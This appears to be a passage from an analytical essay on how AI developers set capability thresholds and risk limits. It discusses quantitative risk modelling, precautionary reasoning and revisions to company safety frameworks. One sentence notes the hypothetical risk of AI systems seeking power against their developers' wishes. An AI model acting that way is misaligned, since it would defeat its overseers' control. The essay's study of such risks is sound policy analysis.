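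They also object that the frameworks identify risks one at a time and never estimate the total. A developer might show that each threat it ignores is unlikely and still face a large risk overall. If it ignored a hundred independent threats, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be nearly 10 percent.

Howell takes gaps like these as a reason to give up on risk management for this kind of danger, while Collman and his co-authors want developers to do more of it. They ask each company to publish its estimate of the total risk it is imposing, how far its safeguards reduce that risk, how often its tests miss a dangerous capability, and how much remaining risk it will accept. The rate of missed capabilities matters because users with better tools may later get more out of a model than its testers did. A test result is therefore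 only a lower bound on the model's ability, and a model that scores below the threshold may still be able to exceed it.

The estimate should cover even dangers nobody has thought of. In a footnote, they give an example of an acceptable statement, in which a company puts the chance of catastrophe through unanticipated pathways at 5 percent. They think a guess within a factor of ten is much better than none, because people should respond very differently to a 20 percent and a 0.2 percent chance of disaster.

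Asking companies for a number about the unknown is consistent with accusing them of overconfidence if the number is meant to expose a belief they already act on when they release a model. Collman and his co-authors predict that such beliefs would look poorly justified once published, and they regard that as a reason to ask. Their own expectation of disaster doesn't rest on a formal risk assessment either. Their essay is a good argument that developers owe the public an account of their beliefs, but it gives much less reason to think that anyone could produce a well-founded figure.

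### Choosing a limit before an estimate

Koessler and colleagues ask, more modestly, that companies derive their capability thresholds from a limit on risk. That limit might be that a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

Calculating risk would let a developer compare its thresholds in a common unit. A developer might define its biology threshold by what a beginner can do in a laboratory with a model's help, and its cyber threshold by which computer systems a model can break into. Nobody can tell from those descriptions whether the two thresholds allow the same amount of harm. If the developer estimated that harm in expected deaths or dollars, it might find that one threshold allows a hundred times as much as the other, and it would know where to spend more on safety.

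Koessler and colleagues admit that estimates would bring this benefit even without a limit. The limit is meant to bind the company, whose staff will find it harder to talk themselves into a launch if they set the acceptable level a year earlier. A limit on harm also leaves companies free to choose their safeguards, so regulators don't have to prescribe measures that may soon be out of date.

Koessler and colleagues concede that the risk estimates are unreliable, partly for lack of past incidents. Researchers also don't understand well why models fail, and no single organisation has all the relevant knowledge. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might want to attack and how capable those attackers are.

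A limit also gives a company a reason to lower the estimate instead of the risk. One proposed partial remedy is to divide the work. For a biological attack, one assessor would judge only how much the model helps with the idea, another how much it helps with obtaining materials, and others would assess the later steps, up to release. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily steer the overall estimate.

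Even an honest assessor has to choose a baseline for measuring the model's contribution to risk. Koessler and colleagues usually want limits to apply to the absolute increase in risk from a model, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than one in deaths from shark attacks. But if every company includes its rivals' models in the baseline, each can reason that an attacker would have found help elsewhere, and all of them can release models that none would have released alone.

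The industries that Koessler and colleagues cite as examples have not solved how to choose a limit either. The American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is strict, since a single aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. Many regulators also set the same limit on an individual's risk, a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, and most seem to have copied it from each other. But for accidents that kill a thousand people, the annual probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion.

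Part of that spread comes from different attitudes to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit allows an accident with ten deaths once in 100,000 years, but one with a hundred deaths only once in ten million years. Making the limit a hundred times stricter for ten times the deaths reflects a choice about how much worse one large accident is than ten small ones, which engineers can't derive from reactor data. AI catastrophes would fall at the large end of the scale, where the existing limits give the least guidance.

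Koessler and colleagues want estimates only to inform decisions. A company could therefore find that its capability threshold allows more risk than its own limit and still leave the threshold alone, either because the capability has large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This answers the accusation that they treat an incalculable risk as calculable. But it weakens their case, because a limit that a company may overrule does much less to restrain it when it wants to launch. They suggest that exceeding the limit could at least trigger a notice to the board or the regulator, or further tests by outsiders, which would leave a record of any override.

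### From an opinion to a distribution

SaferAI, a research organisation that also rates developers' frameworks, published a set of papers in December 2025 on how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. In one of them, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that a capability is a source of risk, not a risk in itself. A model's score on a hacking test should therefore be one input to a calculation, with the result expressed in terms of harm and likelihood.

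*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out a procedure for estimating AI risk. Analysts choose a scenario by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. They split it into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage from a successful attempt. They first estimate these for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Then they ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on a standard test. When a new model appears, analysts use its test score to make a new estimate without interviewing experts again.

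An expert gives a range as well as a best estimate. She might say that the chance of getting past a company's login system is most likely 30 percent, and that she is 90 percent sure it lies between 15 and 50. Software then fits a curve to her answer. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the beta distribution, a family of curves limited to values between zero and one. The software draws a random value from her curve for each factor, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The results show how often each level of damage comes up if her beliefs are right.

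The analysts do the same for every expert and pool the results. This is better than averaging the experts' answers first, because it shows where the experts disagree. If one expert's results cluster around a million dollars and another's around a billion, the pooled distribution has two humps.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine cyberattack scenarios. Nine security experts gave two rounds of estimates for one scenario, with a discussion in between. For the other eight, the team experimented with using language models as simulated experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the estimated risk.

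The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Some of that is arithmetic, because a probability can't exceed one, while the number of attackers has no fixed limit. The simulated experts tended to predict less uplift than the humans and gave narrower ranges, and the gap grew as the test tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but they published them so that other experts could say which ones they reject.

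The white paper *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, from the University of California, Berkeley, criticises developers for treating thresholds as yes-or-no, so that a model just below the line counts as safe and one just above it as risky. As another way to organise expert judgement, it recommends a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. In the paper's phishing example, the variables include how convincing the model's messages are, how well filters catch them, and how many attacks occur. Each variable has a few possible states, whose probabilities depend on the variables with arrows leading into it. When new evidence changes one probability, the software recalculates the others.

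Some of the evidence comes from experiments, such as one the white paper cites in which 54 percent of recipients clicked on links in messages from an automated phishing system. The click rate was about the same for messages from human experts and 12 percent for ordinary phishing messages. Where data are scarce, analysts use expert opinion, weighting each expert's opinion as if it were a certain number of observed cases.

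Suppose an expert thinks 60 percent of AI-written phishing messages get past a filter, and analysts count her opinion as equal to 20 observed messages, 12 of which got through. A test then finds that 24 of 80 messages get through. The combined total is 36 out of 100, so the estimate falls from 60 to 36 percent. If the analysts had counted her opinion as 500 messages, the estimate would have fallen only to 56 percent. The method makes the weight given to the opinion explicit, but someone still has to choose that weight.

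The Berkeley authors present their network as an illustration of the method and list its weaknesses. Industry reports may exaggerate a threat to sell security products, and a network soon goes out of date if nobody maintains it. They also accept that statistics can't settle what counts as intolerable, because that is a social question.

### What a damage estimate looks like

The following figures are all invented. Suppose Heron's developer wants to know how much extra damage the model would cause through one kind of cyberattack. Its analysts expect 100 attempts a year, of which 0.1 percent succeed without the model. They think Heron would double the success rate, which is a relative rise of 100 percent, and that each success does 100 million dollars of damage. The added damage per year, in dollars, is

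$$100 \times 0.001 \times 1 \times 100{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

The company has set itself a limit of 50 million dollars of added damage a year, so Heron seems to pass comfortably.

The analysts, however, are only 90 percent confident that each of their four figures is within a factor of ten of the truth. Their 90 percent range is 10 to 1,000 for the number of attempts, and $10 million to $1 billion for the damage per success. They treat each figure as the median of a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. An estimate is therefore as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. They also assume that the four errors are independent.

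If all four errors went the same way, the result could be wrong by a factor of 10,000. That is unlikely, because independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the spread grows with the square root of the number of equally uncertain factors, so four factors double it:

$$10^{\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2+1^2}} = 10^2 = 100$$

The 90 percent interval for the added damage therefore extends a factor of 100 either side of 10 million dollars, from about 100,000 dollars to about 1 billion. The limit of 50 million falls well inside this interval. On these assumptions, Heron has roughly a 28 percent chance of exceeding the limit.

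The company's limit is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether the median or the average damage should stay under 50 million. The median is 10 million, but a few enormous outcomes pull the average up to about 500 million. The company can release Heron if it compares the median with its limit, but Heron exceeds the limit tenfold if the company uses the average, or expected damage, which is the usual measure in cost-benefit analysis. Nearly nine-tenths of that average comes from the worst 5 percent of the distribution, where the analysts have the least evidence and the result depends heavily on their choice of a log-normal curve.

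The calculation also assumes, for convenience, that the factors are independent. A model that makes attacks more successful may also attract more attackers and give them access to richer targets, so an analyst who underestimates one factor has probably underestimated the rest. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of factors on the logarithmic scale, the interval would run from about $7,000 to more than $14 billion.

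In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe that most current models assume independence and that the assumption "is rarely justified". Correcting it isn't simple, because any two factors might be correlated and somebody has to estimate each correlation. A model with five factors has ten pairs to consider, and a model with ten factors has forty-five.

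### What the width of the range is good for

An interval this wide doesn't count against more calculation. The developer was just as uncertain before the analysis, and it now knows that a comfortable-looking estimate of 10 million dollars doesn't show that Heron is within the limit. It would not have learned this under a framework that described the uplift as "not significant".

The calculation also shows that the developer would do better to learn a little about each factor than to perfect one of its tests. Perfect knowledge of any three factors wouldn't settle the question, because even if all three turned out as expected, doubt about the fourth would leave a range from 1 million to 100 million dollars. If the analysts instead knew each one to within a factor of two, and the medians held, the range would shrink to between 2.5 million and 40 million dollars, which is below the limit.

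In a real case, some factors would be more uncertain than others, which would make the priorities clearer. Murray and colleagues want analysts to use risk models to find the largest sources of doubt and direct new evaluations at them. If the widest disagreement is about how many people will attempt an attack, another test of the model's hacking skill won't reduce it much, and investigators would learn more by studying criminals.

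Some decisions don't require an estimate of total annual damage. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models could give very different estimates of that total and still identify the same safeguards as most helpful. That result could guide spending, but it would be less useful to a regulator deciding whether a company has broken a limit. The researchers accept that a risk model may be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for the other.

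### The pathway with no factor

A critic can accept all of this and reply that the wide interval reflects uncertainty about only the four listed factors. It leaves out pathways that nobody has listed, which is the gap Carpenter and his co-authors described. Analysts wouldn't close that gap by widening their ranges or adding ten more scenarios.

Jackson and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the risk, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of what could happen. Limits and assurances of safety require an upper bound. If the listed scenarios came to 80 million dollars a year and the analysts were sure of the figure, Heron would exceed the 50-million limit whatever else might go wrong. But a total of 20 million wouldn't show that Heron was within the limit. This kind of calculation can therefore give a good reason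 to stop, but a company that wants to release a model needs to show that the risk is within the limit.

Collman and his co-authors' answer is to put a number on the unlisted pathways too. A year of police reports could correct a bad estimate of the number of attacks, but it isn't clear what would correct a claim that unlisted pathways carry a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. A company could claim 0.1 percent instead, and nobody could show that it was wrong. Koessler and colleagues worry about the incentive to produce low estimates, which would be worst for this number.

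Collman and his co-authors mention a practice that could supply a little evidence. Petroleum companies often distinguish risks they had formally documented from risks they had not expected, and investigators of accidents and near misses try to move risks out of the unexpected group. An AI developer could keep a similar record of its incidents. If six of its last twenty serious incidents had happened in ways that weren't on its list of risks, it could hardly claim that the list was nearly complete. The record would show how well the developer foresees ordinary failures, but it might be of little use for predicting catastrophes.

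Touzet and colleagues offer a different remedy. They compared five fields, from nuclear power to finance, and found that all combine probability estimates with deterministic requirements, which guarantee that a system will withstand certain events, however unlikely. Some of these guarantees also protect against unforeseen causes. A reactor's containment building, for example, can hold back radioactive material whichever pipe bursts, as long as the accident doesn't exceed what the building can withstand.

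Such guarantees are mostly unavailable for advanced AI. Developers produce a model by training it on data and can't fully explain how it works, whereas engineers design a containment building from known principles. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until that research succeeds, they have a method for estimating the listed dangers but no comparable protection against unlisted ones.

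## The reply that thresholds are provisional

A defender of capability thresholds can accept most of this and still think developers are right to use them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, grants that the early ones were vague and had little justification. He thinks companies should publish them anyway, because nobody yet knows how to write good ones and the fastest way to learn is to try some.

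In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) starts from how much a proper risk assessment would require. The American nuclear regulator quantifies the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor's core. To do the same for AI-assisted biological weapons, analysts would need to know which steps a model can help with, for which weapons and which attackers, how much it helps each attacker, and which safeguards would stop a determined user or thief. When Karnofsky wrote, they had no past cases to study, because the worry was about models that didn't exist yet. Solid answers might come only after someone had built a model that clearly posed the danger, and by then the danger might already be large.

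Karnofsky wants companies to treat risk management as they treat their products, by releasing a rough version, noticing what goes wrong and improving it. He compares an early if-then commitment to a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that a company can usefully try out. Other industries took decades to develop mature risk management, and he thinks AI could easily take as long. Given that wait, he finds it unappealing and unrealistic for developers to stop until the science is ready, as some people want, or for governments to leave AI unrestricted until then, as others want.

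He also warns people who take this approach not to confuse it with risk management in mature industries. Companies will often explain their commitments badly and change them later. He thinks critics would achieve more by checking how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them, than by complaining about a lack of rigour.

Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. In January 2025, a month after the article appeared, he joined Anthropic full-time to work mainly on its framework, as he recounts in a later essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). These interests are relevant because he would let companies write their own rules for now, although he also thinks governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than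 developers would regulate themselves.

The case against waiting for a mature science is persuasive, but it doesn't settle where a company should put a threshold. A company that has to guess can choose a strict threshold or a lenient one. Kasirzadeh wants much more conservative thresholds and staged releases, without asking anyone to wait for that science.

The comparison with software is also weaker than it looks, because a software company learns from thousands of crash reports, while an AI developer can't learn where to put a threshold by watching catastrophes. Suppose a developer's thresholds let through models that together carry a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 90 percent. If the yearly chance were only 0.1 percent, it would be 99.5 percent. After five years without a catastrophe, the developer would therefore know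 very little about which kind of threshold it had. It could still learn whether its tests give consistent results and how easily people get round its safeguards, which would improve almost everything except its judgement about how much danger to allow.

### How the companies described their own thresholds

Developers were fairly frank at the start that their thresholds were provisional. Google DeepMind called its 2024 framework "exploratory" and said it had based the thresholds on preliminary analysis. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) said that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risk had "fallen far short of where we need to be", and it called its own risk levels "speculative". Anthropic announced its first policy as "our current best guess, and an early iteration".

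The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the numerical estimation of AI risk as "nascent". The Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise for now, and Koessler and colleagues likewise advise companies to rely on them. The Forum says risk thresholds could give companies a more direct basis for decisions "if and when robust estimation methods are available".

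### What makes a placeholder defensible

If a capability threshold is meant to be provisional, its author should label it as a placeholder, revise it on evidence and name something that would replace it. Similarly, a council might set a temporary speed limit on a new road before anyone knows how people will drive on it. The council isn't pretending to know the right speed if it labels the limit temporary, changes it when crash reports give it reason to, and has commissioned a survey to settle the permanent limit. Without the survey, "temporary" would mean only that the council might change its mind.

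The early frameworks clearly labelled their thresholds as provisional, but a record of revisions took longer to develop. In December 2024 Karnofsky could find few public updates. By June 2025 the Forum could cite second-generation frameworks from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as evidence that companies revise the risks they cover as their understanding changes.

The number of revisions doesn't show whether a company is responding to evidence, because it may revise its rules after learning something about the danger or after watching a rival ignore it. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer has verifiably released a comparable system without similar protections. OpenAI must then confirm that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit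 the change, but a competitor's behaviour still triggers it. The Forum warns that companies may produce "risk creep" if they judge each model only by what it adds to existing dangers. For example, if every release raises the risk by 5 percent and each company treats that increase as negligible, twenty releases multiply the original risk by about 2.7.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observes that companies published their thresholds without explaining how they had chosen them. He doesn't blame them, because thorough research might have taken years. He hopes that public analyses will eventually show which threats are credible, which safeguards would reduce them, and whether the benefits outweigh the downsides. Some of that work would be numerical. He suggests forecasting panels, experiments in which human experts advise beginners as a future AI model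 might, and explicit models like those economists use to estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide.

Karnofsky also proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests of a dangerous capability that anyone could practically run. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as producing a biological weapon. Most developers' tests were much easier than that. A model that failed them was probably far from the threshold, but passing them was weak evidence that a model had reached it, so easy tests become less useful as models improve. A model that passed a limit eval might still be harmless in practice, but nobody would have a feasible way left to show it. He thinks developers should arguably then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

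His own candidate thresholds are good examples of placeholders. He looked for threats with a "nontrivial" chance of causing more than 100 billion dollars of damage, or a "substantial" chance of causing more than 10 billion. He says the case for damage on this scale is probably weaker for his two cyberattack thresholds than for some of the others, and that further analysis may overturn it. Readers can see which guesses are shaky and what would change them. They could learn less from the companies' frameworks where these used words like "significantly" without elaboration.

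### Rough rules that become law

Karnofsky accepts much of the worry that a rough rule will become hard to change once lawmakers copy it. A company can revise its own rule whenever it likes, but every change to a statute starts another political fight, perhaps with a different coalition in power. Giving an agency the job of revising the rule doesn't fully solve this, because legislators may find it just as hard to take the agency's powers away.

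Karnofsky answers that lawmakers should require good practices without fixing the thresholds. They could, for example, oblige companies to publish a framework and submit to outside audits, but leave the details to the companies. In an earlier primer, written for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, he thought it too early to make particular if-then commitments compulsory, though he imagined some practices might be ready for formal standards in about two years. By February 2026, he was reporting that the most promising laws largely required companies to have a policy, and that legislators hadn't come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards.

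So far, lawmakers have mostly avoided writing bad guesses into law by leaving the guessing to developers. They may still copy the general design, with its short list of dangers and its levels of capability, and that could be harder to revise than any single threshold. Anthropic wants the governance of AI risk to be both "iterative" and "exportable", but a rule is easier for others to adopt once its author has stopped changing it.

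### Attention to the dangers on the list

A company's staff may also use a threshold to decide what to work on and neglect whatever it leaves out. Karnofsky admits in the Carnegie Endowment primer that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of. He replies that safeguards often work against more than one threat. Protecting model weights from theft, for example, makes misuse harder whether the thief wants to build a weapon or do something no analyst has imagined.

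This is a good reply, but his later experience at Anthropic counts against his example. In the 2026 essay, he says the company's policy led to a serious effort to improve security, much of it aimed at protecting model weights. One measure limited how quickly data could leave the company's systems. He now worries that these priorities may have led Anthropic to underinvest in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of attacks. He is also unsure whether making models highly resistant to misuse on a few topics was better than making them somewhat resistant on many.

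Karnofsky was arguing for a looser policy when he wrote this, so he had a reason to stress the old one's faults. But he also says that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very like the old policy. The faults and the benefit probably both arise because a threshold concentrates effort, which is valuable if it targets the right danger and wasteful otherwise.

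A company can reduce the waste by looking for dangers outside its list. The Forum reports that some developers study how people use their models after release and consult experts in fields that their frameworks don't cover. This lets them add dangers to the list, though only those that somebody notices.

### Promises that the author can rewrite

The most damaging objection is that a rule doesn't bind a company that can revise it at will. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised a framework that would "evolve over time", but in the same sentence sought to establish "clear expectations and accountability in its initial form". The company's own board had to approve changes, after consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

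Some outsiders paid more attention to accountability than to evolution. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment and said that people should hold the company to it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust.

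Karnofsky replies that he always saw the policy as a first version, and that critics had turned it into a "sacred cow". He thinks such policies work mainly because staff know that the company has publicly adopted a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. He also denies that Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it pleased, since he began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. A rigid promise may also bind a company to a measure that no longer does much for safety.

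A year of internal argument is a real constraint, and Karnofsky is right that a bad rule shouldn't survive just because someone promised to keep it. But uncertainty about the risk justifies only some revisions. A developer that learns its biology test overstates what beginners can do has a reason to move the threshold. If it learns that competitors won't stop, it may have a reason to abandon its promise to stop, but it has learned nothing about how dangerous its own model is. In 2023 METR recommended that companies write an exception for that situation into their policies, so careful readers had some warning. But a reader who saw only "our current best guess" would have expected the guess to change, and might reasonably have expected companies to keep their promise to stop.

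A company could commit to a threshold for a while and still keep most of the flexibility. For example, once the trial results were in, Heron's developer could use what it learned to change the biology threshold for its next model, but not for Heron. It could also ask someone outside the company to approve its reasons for the change.

### What "provisional" assumes

Karnofsky's reply rebuts the accusation that developers have mistaken an incalculable risk for a calculable one, because a company that calls its threshold a guess hasn't made that mistake. But he rebuts the accusation by conceding its premise that nobody can yet calculate the risk, and in saying "yet" he assumes that somebody eventually will.

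It is reasonable to hope that research will fill some of the gaps in knowledge. Larger trials can measure uplift more precisely, and investigators can learn more about how many people attempt attacks. Other gaps are unlikely to close. No amount of research will prove that a list of dangers is complete. Developers also keep changing the systems they are trying to measure, whereas a drug stays the same while regulators study it.

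Better measurement also won't tell people how much risk to tolerate. Karnofsky expects that judgement calls about likelihood and risk tolerance will "inevitably play a large role" in if-then commitments, because the analysis of threats will never be as conclusive as one would like. By 2026 he was even less hopeful about analysing the risk that AI systems might seek power against their developers' wishes. He saw a real chance that researchers would have only a "deeply limited" understanding of that risk and would have to make an educated guess.

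If the estimates are never produced, the provisional thresholds become permanent policy, and their defenders need a reason that doesn't depend on a future calculation. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer offers one. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who think they will never arrive can agree on the same if-then commitment, because the first group expects it to produce safeguards soon and the second expects it to require little more than testing. The two groups don't need to agree on a probability, but they do need to accept the same threshold, and they may not if they disagree about how much danger is tolerable.

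## The reply that thresholds are precautionary

Another defence of capability thresholds is that they can assign the burden of proof without measuring risk, so it doesn't depend on any future calculation. On this view, the developer must apply the safeguards unless it can show that its model lacks the dangerous capability, which means they apply when the evidence is inconclusive.

In Heron's first trial, for example, the result of eleven successes against six was compatible with both a useless model and a very helpful one. Suppose the developer had defined "substantial" uplift beforehand as a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of people who finish.

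If the rule requires proof of danger, the staff apply the safeguards only once they have shown that Heron helps. They haven't shown this, because the confidence interval includes zero, so they release Heron with ordinary protections. If the rule requires proof of safety, they apply the safeguards unless they have shown that the uplift is below 20 points. The interval also extends well above 20, so they add the filters and the tighter security. The staff can follow either rule without estimating the chance of an attack.

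The two rules also give the developer different incentives when it designs a trial. Under the first, the developer benefits from a small, noisy trial because it will rarely prove anything. Under the second, a noisy result means the safeguards are still required, so the developer can avoid them only by running a better trial. If Heron made no difference, and 30 percent of people finished with or without it, a trial with about 165 volunteers would have a four-in-five chance of showing that the uplift was below 20 points.

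*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches how a developer might meet such a burden. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In an "inability argument", the developer claims that its system is incapable of causing serious harm. The developer divides this claim into a series of red lines and gives evidence that the system crosses none of them.

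### What the law means by precaution

The precautionary principle developed in environmental law in the 1980s. Small island states argued for the principle during climate negotiations in 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador said of conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Under the best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the principle now obliges states to regulate AI because of the possibility of human extinction.

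The Rio wording lets a government act without proof of danger, but it doesn't require anyone to prove safety. Some documents go further. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982), an activity should not proceed if people do not fully understand its potential adverse effects. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that the dumping would be harmless.

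To justify shifting the burden, Druzin and colleagues draw on Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who argued in 1995 that whoever threatens the damage may hold most of the information about it. His argument applies fairly well to AI developers. It fits capability thresholds better than risk thresholds, because a developer knows more than anyone else about what its model can do but may know less than a government about who would misuse it.

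The same court held in 2010 that a precautionary approach doesn't automatically reverse the burden of proof, and Druzin and colleagues accept that the reversal still lacks sufficient international support. A developer can adopt the reversal voluntarily, but a framework described as "precautionary" could place the burden on either side.

### Margins and early warnings

A developer that waits for a model to reach the threshold may act too late, because it tests only at intervals, safeguards take time to build, and users may later get more capability out of the model than the testers did. A precautionary developer therefore sets a warning level some way below the threshold.

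Suppose Heron's biology threshold corresponds to a score of 80 percent on a test of correcting laboratory mistakes. Earlier models gained up to 12 points between rounds of testing, and better tools added up to 8 more after release, so the staff might set the alarm at 60. If Heron scores 63, it hasn't reached the threshold, but the staff start preparing the safeguards because they can't assume that the next version will stay below 80.

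Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run such tests, which it called "early warning evaluations", often enough to have notice before a model reached a threshold. According to a critical forum post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, the buffer before a threshold was to cover at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. In April 2026 the company added a lower set of "Tracked Capability Levels". These trigger assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

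*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes testing for "precursory capabilities", smaller skills that a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. These tests suit a rule that requires proof of safety, because if a smaller skill is necessary, a model without it can't have the dangerous one. The inference is less secure for misuse, where a human might supply the missing skill.

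Setting a margin requires some of the calculation that precaution was supposed to avoid. An alarm 20 points below the threshold is no use if the next model improves by 30, so the developer needs some forecast of progress. A wider margin protects against a bad forecast but also puts safeguards on more models that are harmless.

### When the exact probability doesn't matter

Suppose safeguards for a model would cost 100 million dollars and the catastrophe they are meant to prevent would cost 100 billion. The ratio is the same as for the 20-million-dollar safeguards against a 20-billion-dollar attack, so these safeguards also pay for themselves in expectation if they reduce the chance of catastrophe by an amount, $d$, greater than 0.1 percentage points. If they stopped only half of all attacks, the chance without them would have to be above 0.2 percent.

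If credible estimates of $d$ ran from 0.5 to 20 percent, the safeguards would be worth between 500 million and 20 billion dollars, and analysts whose estimates differed by a factor of forty would all have to recommend them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this breakeven analysis. It works when uncertainty is "bounded", meaning that people know the range of possible values but can't give probabilities within it, and when the whole range falls on one side of the breakeven point.

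If the estimates run from 0.01 to 5 percent instead, the safeguards are worth anything from 10 million to 5 billion dollars, and calculation no longer settles whether they are worth their cost. An analyst could get an answer by weighting the estimates. If she gave the 5 percent estimate a weight of one in fifty and the 0.01 percent estimate the rest, the average would be just under 0.11 percent, and the safeguards would be worth slightly more than they cost. But a sceptic can reject her weights. Treating every probability in the range as equally likely doesn't help either. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, since nobody has a reason to believe that they are equally likely.

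A precautionary developer can compare the two mistakes it might make. Adding the safeguards wastes an expected 90 million dollars if the low estimate is right, while leaving them out forgoes a net gain of 4.9 billion dollars if the high estimate is right. A developer with no idea which estimate is right can still prefer to risk the smaller mistake, without making any claim about the true probability.

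The comparison can go the other way. If the safeguards cost 3 billion dollars, adopting them needlessly would waste almost 3 billion, while failing to adopt them when needed would forgo only 2 billion. Under a stricter rule, which decision theorists call maximin, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule would still require the safeguards, because paying 3 billion is better than suffering a 100-billion-dollar catastrophe.

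### Tokson's case for acting anyway

The law professor Matthew Tokson uses maximin to defend regulation. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he replies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued that governments shouldn't restrict freedom on the basis of probabilities that reasonable people can reject. He thinks this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. Governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without being able to fully quantify the dangers, although he concedes that AI is more uncertain than any of these.

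He asks readers to imagine scientists telling a government agency that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians. The scientists can't quantify the risk precisely, but most researchers in the field think the technology is likely to be remarkably dangerous. He thinks it would be absurd for the agency to do nothing until the figures improve. When a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he wants policymakers to choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, and he considers AI a prime example. He supported California's SB 1047, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers, but the governor vetoed the bill two weeks after the article appeared.

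The example of the imaginary agency is a good argument against demanding precise numbers, but the scientists in it already agree that the technology is probably dangerous. For AI, Tokson relies on a survey in which most experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. The median among AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament was 3 percent. Both figures are alarming, but the support of "a majority of experts" is weaker evidence if it depends on which experts were surveyed.

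He also thinks the probability can be estimated, by multiplying the chance that someone builds an AI system more capable than people, the chance that it is misaligned with human interests, and the chance that it then causes extinction. Each step has partial precedents, such as chess programs that beat grandmasters or invasive species that wiped out native ones. But if credible estimates ran from 20 to 80 percent for the first step and from 5 to 50 percent for each of the others, the product could be anywhere from 0.05 to 20 percent. Such precedents can show that the danger is worth considering, but not whether its probability is above or below a 0.1 percent threshold.

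Tokson accepts that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers estimated that the uncertain benefits it held back outweighed the uncertain harms. This is sensible, but it departs from maximin, which ignores benefits unless they change the worst case.

### Sunstein's conditions

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, has written about this problem for two decades and is much more hesitant. He explains the appeal of maximin with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gives you $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each result is, B seems the obvious choice.

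Gardiner took his conditions from John Rawls. People should follow maximin when they can't assign reliable probabilities, when they care little about what they would give up, and when the worst outcome of the alternative is unacceptable. Gardiner added that the threat must be credible. Sunstein observes that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability. So even a precautionary rule first needs a rough calculation to decide which threats it should cover.

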